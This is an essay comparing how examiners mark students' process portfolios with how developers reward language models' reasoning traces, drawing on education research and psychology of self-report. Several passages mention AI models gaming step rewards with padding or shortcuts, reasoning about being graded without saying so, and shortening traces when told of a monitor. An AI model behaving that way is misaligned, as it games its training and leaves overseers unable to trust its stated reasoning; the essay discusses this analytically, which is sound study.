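# What marking students' creative process suggests about rewarding AI reasoning

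## Marking the process in creative education and rewarding the steps of a model

Teachers of art, design and craft often mark both a student's finished piece and a record of how the student made it, such as a sketchbook, a folder of trials and notes, or a project diary. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a related choice. Many of these models write out a series of steps before they answer. When developers use rewards to train such a model, they can reward only the answer or the written steps as well.

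English examiners have marked students' records of their creative process since about 1970. In 2022, AI researchers published their first thorough comparison of rewarding a model's reasoning steps and rewarding only its final answer. Neither group could watch the work itself, so both relied on a written record of it.

### What a process record contains

A process record is any document that somebody offers as evidence of how they did a piece of work. The best-known one in schools is the portfolio. According to Stables, in *The use of portfolios for assessment in Design and Technology Education*, some teachers use the word for a container for a student's best work, while others use it for the place where ideas develop, with the early attempts left in. An examiner looking for evidence of process needs those early attempts, so a process portfolio is a collection of sketches, trials, notes and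 decisions that a student submits to show how a piece of creative work developed.

A sketchbook usually holds the drawn work, such as studies from life, rough versions and colour tests, with remarks in the margin. A process journal is closer to a diary, in which the student keeps a dated or continuous account of ideas, choices and reflections during the work. Carrington School's *Assessment Objective 3 (AO3)*, a guide for art students and their parents, advises keeping a process journal and adding to it every day, even on days away from school.

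Brunner (2009), in *A record of the design process*, studied the "process book" at one interior design programme in the American Midwest. The book held all the notes, sketches, drawings and research that went into a project. Brunner interviewed the programme's five teachers and six of its students. The teachers required the book for several reasons. It held students to account during a long project and stored ideas that might be useful later. Teachers could also use it to see how a student's thinking developed, and to check a designer's claim to have reached a solution in a particular way. One teacher said that if she were hiring a student, she would learn more from the process book than from the finished product, because she could not tell from the product alone how the person thought.

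Her complaint is the main argument for marking process. A well-made coffee table looks the same whether the student designed it or copied it from a magazine. It also looks the same whether the joints came right first time, the student failed four times and learned a great deal, or a teacher did the hard parts.

In *Examining GCSE Design and Technology*, an article on the 1998 examinations, the director of the Nuffield Design and Technology Project, a curriculum project in London, argued that the folder is there to provide evidence of the student's struggle to turn an idea into a product, which is hidden from anyone who did not work alongside them. The director wanted the folder to show the student's individual signature and tell a clear, consistent and coherent story of their decisions. Design work is often not very coherent while it is going on, so asking for a coherent story conflicts slightly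 with asking for evidence of the process.

### How English examinations came to mark process

Practical examinations in England included project work before they assessed process. In *Assessment of Design Based Project Work*, a 1970s article, Hilsum recalled the early days of projects in the Certificate of Secondary Education (CSE), one of the two examinations that English pupils then took at sixteen. Workshops filled with sea-grass stools and coffee tables, often copied from illustrations. Hilsum thought the end product was perhaps enough evidence while projects tested mostly hand skills. That changed when teachers began to use projects to develop analysis and judgement.

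Stables describes three new examinations from around 1970. The London board's Ordinary Level in design and technology, taken at sixteen, had until then consisted of a written test and a practical test. George Hicks, its chief examiner, thought it lacked a task in which candidates design and make something and document their thinking along the way. Candidates soon learned that full marks depended on making their thinking very clear, and the portfolio of design drawings grew out of that, so from its first years it was partly a response to the mark scheme.

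A CSE course in design was introduced at about the same time and included a practical project and a report on the process behind it. The Oxford Advanced Level in Design was for eighteen-year-olds. Its sponsors hoped that practical work would reveal intellectual ability and original thinking, but they worried about creating an easy option, and had the examiner interview each candidate as well.

Hilsum's account of the CSE course describes how its designers decided what to mark. A research project run by the Schools Council, a national curriculum body, followed pupils through their design projects and noted what they did and, as far as possible, what they thought. From these notes the researchers drew up a list of twelve abilities, including analysing a situation to find a need and judging a solution against the brief. The tenth was the ability to record information and evidence of "observations,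 investigations and decisions". Hilsum classed recording as an "enabling" ability, which pupils used to achieve the more important ones. It was still a separate objective, and a pupil could be better or worse at it than at designing.

Hilsum wrote that much of the evidence might be missing from the paperwork and available only to the teacher who talked with the pupil and watched. He also gave teachers on the course short descriptions of pupils at work, with photographs, and asked which ability each incident showed. Only 54% could match incidents to abilities across the whole range. This was a sorting exercise rather than real marking, but it suggests that a process is hard to interpret even when it is in plain view.

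Explicit objectives took longer to reach the examinations taken at eighteen. The QCA, then responsible for the curriculum and qualifications in England, reviewed two decades of Advanced Level syllabuses and found few stated objectives before a common core was introduced in the 1980s (QCA, 2004). In one early design syllabus, candidates were expected to acquire "a general understanding of the design process", with little further detail.

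### Recording "as work progresses"

English pupils now take the General Certificate of Secondary Education (GCSE) at sixteen, and 27% of them took art and design in 2024/25, according to the government-commissioned Curriculum and Assessment Review. Ofqual, the examinations regulator, sets four objectives for every exam board, and its *GCSE Subject Level Guidance for Art and Design* (2015) weights them at 25% each. Students must develop ideas through investigation, refine work by experimenting with media and techniques, and present a personal response that realises their intentions. The third objective also requires them to "record ideas, observations and insights relevant to intentions as work progresses".

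The *Scheme of assessment* from AQA, one of the exam boards, turns this into marks. A portfolio counts for 60% of the grade and an assignment set by the board for the other 40%. Each carries 96 marks, of which 24 are for recording. Students must include drawing and written annotation as evidence. Teachers place the work in one of six bands, from "minimal" to "exceptional" ability, and then choose among four marks within the band according to whether the evidence only just meets the description or is adequate, clear or convincing. In the top band, work therefore gets between 21 and 24 marks depending on how convincing the evidence is. Every band includes the phrase "as work progresses", but the grid sets aside no marks for when the student did the recording.

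Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Marking rationale* (2026) applies the same objective, word for word, to a student's project on a mop, a bucket and a broom. The student received 5 marks out of 25 for recording, for sensible reasons. The drawings and photographs were relevant but narrow, they missed surface texture and reflections, and the student could have tried other viewpoints or shown the objects in use. These reasons all concern what is on the page rather than whether the drawings came before or after the final composition, which an examiner with only the submission would often be unable to tell.

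Students know that a marker will read these pages. Eduqas' *GCSE Art and Design Assessment Objective Checklist for Students*, from another exam board, tells them that they may use annotation to show how they have met the objectives. A note in the margin of a sketchbook is therefore meant both to help the student think and to persuade the marker. Many schools are unsure how much of this work a student should produce. The Curriculum and Assessment Review heard that students felt that, to reach the higher grades, they had to produce more coursework than the boards strictly require, and that nobody was sure how much time a sketchbook should take. It recommended that the government clarify how much coursework students should produce.

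### Training a model by reward

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text, and writes by choosing one fragment after another. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set these by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The process then repeats with the next problem, many thousands of times.

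*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines the aim of the procedure as maximising expected reward, meaning the average score over the training problems and the model's own outputs. The reward is a number, and the procedure doesn't require the model to want it. But the procedure relies only on that number, so whatever reliably raises the score tends to become more common, whether or not the developer intended it.

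A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes an example of a prompt that produces one. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, with no explanation inside the answer. This layout is convenient for training because a program can extract the answer, compare it with the correct one and ignore the reasoning.

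A score of that kind is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on the final answer or result. It is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Outcome rewards work well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on such checkable rewards as a common and successful way to produce models that reason. A process reward depends on the intermediate steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each step $t$ of the trace gets a score $r_t$, and the reward for a trace of $T$ steps is the sum $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$. Developers can also combine outcome and process rewards.

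Suppose a model is told that three pencils cost 60p and has to find the price of five. One trace divides 60 by 3 to get 20p a pencil, then multiplies by 5 to get 100p. Another subtracts 40 from 60 for no good reason, which also gives 20p, then multiplies by 5 to get 100p. An outcome reward gives both traces 1. A process reward of one point per sound step gives the first trace 2 and the second trace 1.

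There is evidence for this worry. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school problems of about this difficulty. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 16.6% of the test problems wrong. Another, trained to imitate people's written solutions, including the steps, got a similar 14.8% wrong. People then read the traces behind 200 correct answers from each model, and found at least one bad step in 12.4% of the first model's traces and 4.4% of the second's. The readers disagreed a good deal, so the percentages are rough, but the gap fits with later work. In chess, where software can check each claim in a trace, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that outcome rewards alone led to shortcuts instead of sound multi-step reasoning when the model had not first learned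 a structured way to set out its steps.

Having people score each step is slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to do it. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, contrast it with an outcome reward model, which gives a single coarse score to a trace that may be very long. Process reward models are also useful after training, for picking the best of several attempts. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early and influential comparison, a model trained on step-by-step judgements chose better among 500 attempts at a problem than models trained on outcomes. By September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described process reward models as a key component of language models.

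Rewarding steps also has drawbacks. In the pencil example, if the step rewards are simply added up, a model could score higher by adding true but pointless steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that feedback on steps can produce overlong reasoning unless the developer adds some overall constraint. The problem resembles art teachers' worry about the thickness of sketchbooks.

### Process, record and reward

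In both fields, "rewarding the process" means scoring something the process produced. A student's process is what the student did and thought over some weeks, most of which nobody saw, and assessors mark the sketchbook that records it. A model's process is the vast amount of arithmetic it performs for every fragment of text. The reasoning trace is the text that results, and a process reward is a score for that text.

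The record can leave out part of the process even when no one cheats. Brunner asked students how much of their design thinking the process book captured. Of the 48 who replied, about 15% said all of it, a third said most, and the rest said some or very little. There is some direct evidence of a similar gap in models. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in its June 2026 assessment of the model Mythos 5 that the model's reasoning about being graded was significant and "not always verbalized".

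Both a process book and a model's trace can contribute to the work they record, which complicates matters. People design by drawing, and Brunner's students most often chose helping them develop ideas as the process book's most important purpose. A model writes its trace before its answer and draws on that text as it continues, so the trace can be part of the working, unlike a report written the following week. A developer might reasonably hope that rewarding better steps will produce better reasoning, just as Hicks hoped that asking for documented thinking would lead to more thinking.

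Rewarding the record of a process surely improves the work sometimes. But a higher mark can come from better work, which also improves the record, or from a better record of the same work, and the mark is the same either way. Even an audience may alter a record. OpenAI found that telling its model GPT-6 Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its trace disproportionately, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A reward is a stronger incentive to change the record than an audience is. Does the record remain evidence of the process when teachers or developers reward it?

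## Records, reconstructions, rationalisations and fabrications

A neat page in a sketchbook may be a fair copy of an earlier drawing, or the student may have invented it the night before the deadline. It may also give reasons that the student believes but that are wrong. A teacher should respond differently to each case, but the pages can look the same.

### Five kinds of account

Suppose a potter has to hand in a bowl and a process portfolio. On Monday she sketches a wide, shallow bowl on the back of an envelope. On Tuesday she throws it three times. The first two bowls collapse, so she makes the walls of the third steeper. On Thursday she picks a green glaze from a rack of test tiles, mainly because that tile is at the end of the rack, where her hand stops, though she doesn't realise this.

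| Kind of account | Definition | What the potter might hand in |
|---|---|---|
| Record made during the work | Notes, drawings or photographs that the author made while working and has not altered | The envelope |
| Selection | Genuine material from the work, with some of it left out | The envelope and a photograph of the third bowl |
| Reconstruction | An account written afterwards that is openly a tidied version of what happened | A neat drawing with the label "redrawn from my first sketch" |
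| Sincere rationalisation | Reasons that the author believes, but that did not produce the choice | A note explaining that she chose green to suit the steep walls |
| Fabrication | A process record whose author knows that it shows steps that did not happen, or not in that order | A page of glaze trials that she never carried out |

Almost every portfolio is a selection. Leaving things out is harmless if seeing them wouldn't change the reader's judgement of the work. But if the potter leaves out the collapsed bowls, her teacher may believe that the finished bowl came right the first time, even though everything in the portfolio is genuine.

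Redrawing the envelope sketch is fine if she labels the new drawing. If she doesn't, whether the drawing misleads depends on who reads it. A teacher who asked the class for fair copies will recognise it as one. An examiner who gives marks for recording "as work progresses" will probably think it is Monday's drawing, so for that reader it is no longer an open reconstruction.

Now suppose she writes Monday's date on the redrawn sketch. That is a small fabrication, because she knows people will read the date as the day she drew it. She may feel that the date belongs to the idea, which she did have on Monday and has drawn accurately. Backdating a drawing of the steep-walled bowl would be much worse, because the teacher would then credit her with foreseeing a problem that she only discovered when two bowls fell down.

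Her note about the glaze is different, because she believes it. It is a post-hoc rationalisation, which means a reason that someone gives after a choice but that did not lead to it, whether or not the person knows this. If she had known about the tile rack and written about the steep walls anyway, the note would be both a rationalisation and a fabrication.

If she had written the note on Thursday with the tile still in her hand, it would have been a record made during the work, but she would still have been wrong about why she chose green. Likewise, a model's reasoning trace comes before its answer, but researchers still have to test whether it reflects what produced that answer.

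### Faithful, plausible and correct

An account is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer or the work. It is plausible to the extent that it convinces its reader. It is correct if its statements about the subject, such as glazes or arithmetic, are true and support the conclusion. An account can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A potter who writes that she chose green because green pots bring luck in the kiln may be telling the truth about why she chose it. Her account would then be faithful, but it is incorrect, because green pots don't bring luck, and no examiner will find it convincing.

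Another potter writes that she added flux to her glaze to stop it running down the pot. This explanation is incorrect, because flux makes a glaze melt more easily and so tends to make it run more. It isn't faithful either, because she copied the recipe from a friend and thought of the explanation later. But a teacher who knows little about glazes may well believe it.

A potter copies out a chemist's calculation showing that her glaze will shrink at the same rate as the clay. The calculation is right, but it played no part in her choice of glaze. Her teacher doesn't believe she relied on it, knowing that she can't do the sums.

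A marker who has only the page can tell how convincing it is and, with enough expertise, whether it is correct. Faithfulness is harder to check because it depends on events the marker did not see. Marks and rewards therefore tend to go to accounts that are plausible or correct. AQA's grid gives more marks for more convincing evidence, which comes close to rewarding plausibility. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the people who read the traces looked for bad steps, so they were checking correctness. A trace with no bad steps could still omit whatever produced the answer.

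Faithful accounts can also be unimpressive. "My hand stopped there" would be the best explanation of the green glaze, but it would probably get the potter fewer marks than the note about steep walls.

### Container, report and dialogue

The e-scape project, which ran trials in English schools in 2005, aimed to assess design and technology through digital portfolios. In *e-scape e-solutions for creative assessment in portfolio environments*, its team described three kinds of portfolio already in use. The most common was a container, like a box file, into which the student or teacher puts work to show that the student has practised certain skills. In subjects that put more emphasis on process, teachers often asked for a report, in which the student tells the story of the project and how it reached its end, typically in a slide presentation.

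The team objected to both because the student assembles the portfolio after doing the work, so the portfolio plays no part in it. They preferred what they called a dialogue, in which designers talk to themselves on paper during the project. A dialogue portfolio is untidy and contains ideas that go nowhere, half-solutions and reactions to other people's comments. Writing and drawing in it also move the project forward.

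Containers are mostly selections, reports are usually reconstructions, and dialogues are records made during the work. The team objected to making students "reconstruct a sanitised account of the process" after finishing it. They thought creative students particularly resented this task, and that this resentment largely explained why those students did badly in assessments that required it. They gave no figures for this observation, so it may be true of some students but not of many others.

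The team also described reading a dialogue portfolio as "closer to looking inside the head of the learner", which is probably true compared with a slide presentation. But students wrote these portfolios for a marker, as did those who annotated sketchbooks. The team estimated that about half a million students a year were submitting dialogue portfolios in design and technology, and that the portfolio carried about half the marks at GCSE.

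### When it is all right to fake it

In 1986, the software engineers Parnas and Clements gave nearly the opposite advice in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*. Ideally, they wrote, a rational designer would start from a full statement of what the program must do and derive each decision from it, much as a mathematician derives a theorem from axioms. They argued that nobody has ever designed a program this way and probably nobody ever will. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn important details only once they have started building, and some of these details force them to backtrack. They also make mistakes, and sometimes they take on a project to try out a favourite idea.

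Parnas and Clements recommended writing the documents that a rational designer would have written. The designers set out the requirements, then a guide to how the program divides into parts, then a specification for each part, and so on down to the code. When a later change makes one of these documents wrong, they rewrite it and everything that follows from it as if the change had been part of the original design. New programmers therefore read about an orderly sequence of decisions that the designers didn't actually follow.

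They defended this on the grounds that readers want to understand the program and don't need to relive its discovery. They pointed out that a mathematician's first proof is often long and tortured, and that mathematicians publish the simpler one they find later because their readers care whether the theorem is true. Parnas and Clements particularly disliked "stream of consciousness" documents, which the e-scape team would have considered good sketchbooks. Such documents put each piece of information wherever the author was when it came to mind, so nobody can find it again.

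The two groups agree on more than this suggests. Parnas and Clements also objected to documents that programmers write "as an afterthought only because some bureaucrat requires it". In their scheme, programmers design by writing the documents, and a decision doesn't count until somebody has written it down. They also recorded every alternative they had considered and rejected, with the reasons, so that a later programmer could find out why they had chosen the design. An idealised account of this sort preserves some of the most useful parts of the history. Their evidence that the method is worthwhile was a single document of their own, a statement of requirements that testers were still using years after the program went into service.

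Whether an idealised account is legitimate depends largely on what the reader will use it for. Documents that the designers rewrote are just as useful to a programmer repairing the program, and a theorem is no less true because its published proof wasn't the first version. But two mathematicians arguing over who found the theorem first will want dated notes, because the polished proof won't settle it. An examiner marking the development of ideas also needs notes made at the time. So the potter's neat drawing would be fine in a catalogue, or in her portfolio if she labelled it and attached the envelope.

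People read a model's reasoning trace either to check its answer or to learn how the model reached it. A polished derivation works well for checking a piece of mathematics, even if the model found the answer some other way. But it could hide what the model actually did, which a reader needs to know to tell whether the model cheated.

### Learning from a portfolio built afterwards

The e-scape team may have been too hard on portfolios that students build at the end. Turns, Cuddihy and Guan (2010), in *I Thought This Was Going To Be a Waste of Time*, studied one such portfolio assignment in an American mechanical engineering course. The students had spent an eleven-week term designing and making parts for a Stirling engine. Each then wrote a statement about how the course had prepared them to be an engineer, supported by at least three items from their coursework and a note on what each item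 showed. The portfolio counted for only 5% of the grade, and most students got full credit for handing in something complete and readable.

Thirty-five students completed it. The researchers interviewed thirteen, chosen for their very different survey answers. For five of them, the portfolio had been a significant experience. They described seeing how the parts of the course fitted together and remembering work they would otherwise have forgotten. Another five had a similar but milder experience. One of these said his main aim was to finish as quickly as possible, and he used the first three items he could find. The last three saw limited value in the exercise as it stood. One, who had made portfolios before, had at first thought it paternalistic.

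This is evidence that building a portfolio afterwards can teach a student something, but not that it usually does. The researchers picked the thirteen for variety, so the proportions can't be generalised to the class. The study had no comparison group and relied on what students said about their own learning. Turns and colleagues also cite a study of a portfolio tool in Minnesota in which only 18% of active users reported learning a substantial amount.

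One student who had hated the course said that he "tried to convince others of what I don't even believe myself", and in doing so came to see the course as useful. He may have discovered something true about it, since he could explain why an engine that nobody can manufacture cheaply is no use. But a person could talk themselves into a false belief in the same way. A student who writes a persuasive account of her own process may learn from it and also end up less sure of what happened.

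### Wrong reasons in good faith

For decades, psychologists have studied mistakes like the one the potter made about her glaze. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't report what influenced their judgements, and don't notice this because a plausible explanation comes to mind so easily.

Their best-known demonstration works in the same way as the potter's tile rack. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried glance.

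Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart to hold at once. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. One psychology professor said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. Maier first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint rather than the real one.

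People can also credit things that had no effect. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some read a version without a passage describing the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage had no detectable effect on how much the scene moved readers, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact.

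Nisbett and Wilson thought that people mostly arrive at these explanations by judging what would be a likely cause. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody they strongly disliked had been there.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Women read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. For intelligence, their reports closely matched the real effects, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, and 0.14 and 0.11 for the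 other two qualities.

Another group never saw the file and guessed how facts of this sort would affect them. Their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports in every case, including a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. So even the readers who were right may have been so because most people know what makes someone seem intelligent. Each correlation compares only five facts, so the exact figures mean little, but the agreement between the two groups is still worth taking seriously.

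If this theory is right, an art course could make the problem worse. It teaches students which reasons for choosing a glaze sound good, and those reasons will come to mind when they have to explain a choice. Nisbett and Wilson expected delay to make the problem worse too, because people would forget some of the real influences and rely more on stock explanations. A student who annotates a whole sketchbook in the last week may therefore, without being dishonest, write explanations that are conventional and wrong.

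### What people can report

Nisbett and Wilson were fairly open about the weaknesses of their evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and something else may have mattered more to a person's choice than the influence under test. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a good deal about their own minds, including their plans, what they are paying attention to and the intermediate results of their thinking.

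Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the new experiments were open to demand characteristics, the cues that lead people to behave as they think an experimenter wants. They also objected to the argument from outside observers. That objection has some force, because two groups can reach the same answer in different ways. If I remember what I had for breakfast and you guess it correctly, your guess doesn't show that I was guessing too. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argued that researchers had confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper may know that she compared the pairs and chose one, even if she doesn't know what caused her to choose it.

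The most useful reply came from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, because they tried to work out when people's reports are reliable. They assumed that people can report what they are attending to, which stays in short-term memory for a few seconds. People give a concurrent report by thinking aloud during a task, and a retrospective report afterwards, when they may have to search long-term memory and fill the gaps by guessing. On this account, many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants had been asked about something they had never had in mind, such as the effect of a stocking's position on a shopper's choice.

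Ericsson and Simon also separated thinking aloud from giving reasons. In their account, saying words already in one's head should change nothing, and putting a picture into words should mostly take extra time. In one experiment on working out which features of a pair of letters mattered, people who thought aloud (40) solved as many problems as people who worked silently (20), but took about 50% longer.

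Asking for reasons had a larger effect. In an experiment by Gagné and Smith, people had to move a stack of disks from peg to peg under fixed rules. Those who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. This helps a teacher who wants students to think, but it also means that asking students to give reasons in a journal changes the process the journal records.

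Thinking aloud can also correct the stories people tell about creativity. Nisbett and Wilson quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of an important idea that came to him, apparently from nowhere, as he stepped onto an omnibus. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that people give such accounts afterwards, sometimes many years later. They cited a 1937 study by Durkin in which people thought aloud while solving block puzzles. Some reported sudden insights, but the recordings always showed steps leading up to them. A student who writes that the design "just came to me" may have forgotten the steps that led to it.

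Even a concurrent report has gaps. People say less when a task is difficult, and skills they have practised for years leave little in short-term memory to report. An experienced potter could talk the whole time she was making a bowl and never mention most of what her hands were doing. For retrospective reports, Ericsson and Simon advised asking soon afterwards, and asking what the person remembers thinking on a particular occasion. "What were you looking at when you picked up the green tile?" is a better question than "Why did you choose green?", and it is better asked within a few days than at the end of term.

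### Explaining a choice one never made

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but it can't show which shoppers were wrong about their own choices, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, found a way to identify individuals who were wrong.

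The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Each person saw fifteen pairs. On three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People pointed out only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People caught more swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but whether the two faces were alike made no difference.

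Most people explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face now in front of them, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally picked, praising its smile when the woman now in front of them wasn't smiling. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. The researchers found no difference on any of these measures between explanations of real and swapped choices.

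Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. In a follow-up, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was widely cited but which no experimental programme was carrying on. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite or confused to mention it.

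Later work makes that less certain. Detection rates vary widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, including swaps they mentioned only afterwards. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the detection rate among adolescents was about 10% at the time and more than 50% when the researchers asked later. Some of those later answers may be hindsight, since people can easily claim to have spotted a trick once somebody has hinted at one.

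Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for evidence that didn't depend on what people said. In two computer experiments with 64 people in all, they measured the size of participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported the swap, and participants often admitted later that they had noticed and kept quiet. The researchers concluded that people usually detect the swap.

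A wider pupil might mean only that the brain registered a mismatch without the person being aware of it. The experiment was also easier than the original in one respect, because people had five seconds to look at the picture before explaining it. And in the first experiment, only eleven people provided pupil data for swaps that they never reported, even afterwards. Still, together with the later admissions, the result makes it likely that in a fair share of apparent choice blindness, people notice the swap but don't say so.

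That would change how the explanations should be classified. Participants who missed the swap were giving sincere rationalisations, but any who noticed it and explained the choice anyway were making up reasons to go along with the experimenter, which is much closer to fabrication. The confidence and detail of an explanation would be poor guides to whether it was sincere, since they did not even separate the real choices from the swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues at least knew which face each person had pointed to, whereas a teacher reading the potter's note about her green glaze has no such check.

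## How students produce evidence of process after the work is done

Teachers usually see only the finished portfolio, but researchers have sometimes watched pupils make one or asked them afterwards how they did it. Most of this research comes from design and technology, the English school subject in which pupils design and make products. The studies are small, but they agree fairly well on how a portfolio can differ from the work it documents without anyone intending to deceive.

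### Four drawings and one decision

*Design and technology as revelation and ritual* (McCormick, Murphy and Davidson, 1994) follows three boys, B, D and T, whose class of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds was making electronic badges. Each badge had a cartoon face, with two small lights for eyes and a light sensor for a nose.

The teacher led the class through the usual steps of a design project. The pupils copied out a "situation", in which a theme park wanted to sell cheap badges of its cartoon characters. They wrote a design brief and drew a spider diagram of things to consider. For homework they drew four faces as possible designs, and later they picked one. Anyone reading the finished folder would find a problem, a list of requirements, four ideas and a choice between them.

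In the lessons, however, nobody mentioned the considerations again, even in the final evaluation. D's remarks to the teacher implied that he had made his choice before he finished the four drawings. If so, he drew the remaining faces because the task called for four, and he never seriously considered them.

D did nothing dishonest. He drew all four faces himself during the project, and he could have dated each one correctly. But an examiner would probably give him credit for comparing four ideas, though he doesn't seem to have compared them. So a reader can misjudge what a drawing was for even when the record is genuine and was made during the work.

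Later drawings in the folders were misleading in another way. After the homework, the teacher told the pupils to redraw their faces so that they touched all four sides of a 70 mm square, so B had to make a thin carrot fat. Next the pupils drew their chosen face in a 140 mm square, with the eyes and nose where the teacher had fixed them to suit the circuit, and then shrank it to 70 mm again. T's character wore an eye patch, which clashed with the fixed spacing of the eyes. The pupils were adjusting to constraints that the teacher had largely worked out for himself and was revealing one at a time, but on paper the drawings look like a pupil developing an idea through several versions.

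The class also drilled the holes in the badge's face before asking people what they would pay for it. A folder that put the research first would make it seem that the survey had guided the design.

McCormick and colleagues called these steps a ritual and wrote of a "veneer of accomplishment". They were fairly sympathetic to the teacher, who wanted his students to understand a circuit and take home a working badge. He considered the design process a useful framework and saw little point in "banging away" at the brief if the students were happy with the result. There was also some real designing. D worked hard to get the light from the fixed holes to where he wanted the pupils of the eyes, though he was never satisfied with the result.

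Three boys in one class can't show how common any of this is, and the researchers inferred D's early choice from what he said. But the badge was an ordinary class project rather than examination work, so examination marks can't fully explain the ritual. The boys accepted each step without question because it was the next thing to do in the lesson.

### What pupils leave out, and what they add for marks

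Examination coursework gives pupils a stronger reason to think about the reader. Welch, Barlex and Taylor (2005), in *I don't enjoy making the folder*, interviewed seven pupils aged fourteen or fifteen at one English school who were keeping folders for GCSE design and technology. They talked to the three girls and four boys in separate groups.

When the researchers asked what the pupils left out, one girl mentioned "little scribbles" that helped her get started but weren't good enough for the final project. Another included the rough sketches she liked and put designs she thought would be too hard to make in the back of her folder. Only one pupil, a boy, said he included everything.

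Leaving out a scribble may do no harm, but the harder designs at the back of the folder are a greater loss, because rejecting an idea as too hard to make is a design decision, and probably a good one. An examiner who sees only the easier designs may conclude that the student never thought of anything ambitious.

The pupils also added things for the marker. The boys disliked drawing and thought they were bad at it, yet they showed the researchers up to four pages of sketches. One said that the teacher had told them to sketch, and that without the marks he would "just build it straight away". Another had sketches in his folder only because the teacher had told him to put them there. One of the girls talked about presenting the same information as a tally chart and then as a spider diagram. She thought this was "really pointless", but she would lose a few marks if she left it out.

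Yet the same pupils found much of the folder useful. The girl who complained about the charts looked through her earlier work at the start of every lesson to remind herself where she was. One boy said he did as little in his folder as he needed to, but he also said he couldn't see an idea changing while it was only in his head, and that getting it down on paper let him see how to improve it. So requiring pupils to sketch may have produced both padding and better designs, possibly on the same page.

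The teachers had chosen pupils who were interested in the subject, highly motivated and likely to get very good grades. That makes the pupils' complaints more worrying, since these weren't pupils who disliked the subject. But people in a group tend to pick up one another's complaints, and once one boy has said he can't draw, it is easy for the next to agree.

For *Key factors which affect pupils performance in technology project work*, Atkinson (1994) interviewed forty pupils aged fifteen or sixteen from eight schools in the North East of England. She chose them to cover a range of achievement and of attitudes to the design process. Of their comments on early sketches, 62% were positive, and several pupils enjoyed thinking of ideas. But some couldn't see the point of putting ideas on paper when they already knew what they wanted to make. Only 37% of comments on the careful drawings meant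 to develop an idea were positive. Pupils found these drawings slow and difficult, and wanted to get on with making.

Pupils made twice as many positive comments as negative ones about the thinking that annotation involved, and some said that writing notes helped them sort out details. But their comments about the writing itself were all negative, mostly because notes beside a drawing made the page look untidy. A pupil who wants a tidy page therefore has a reason not to write down a thought at the moment when it would be most informative.

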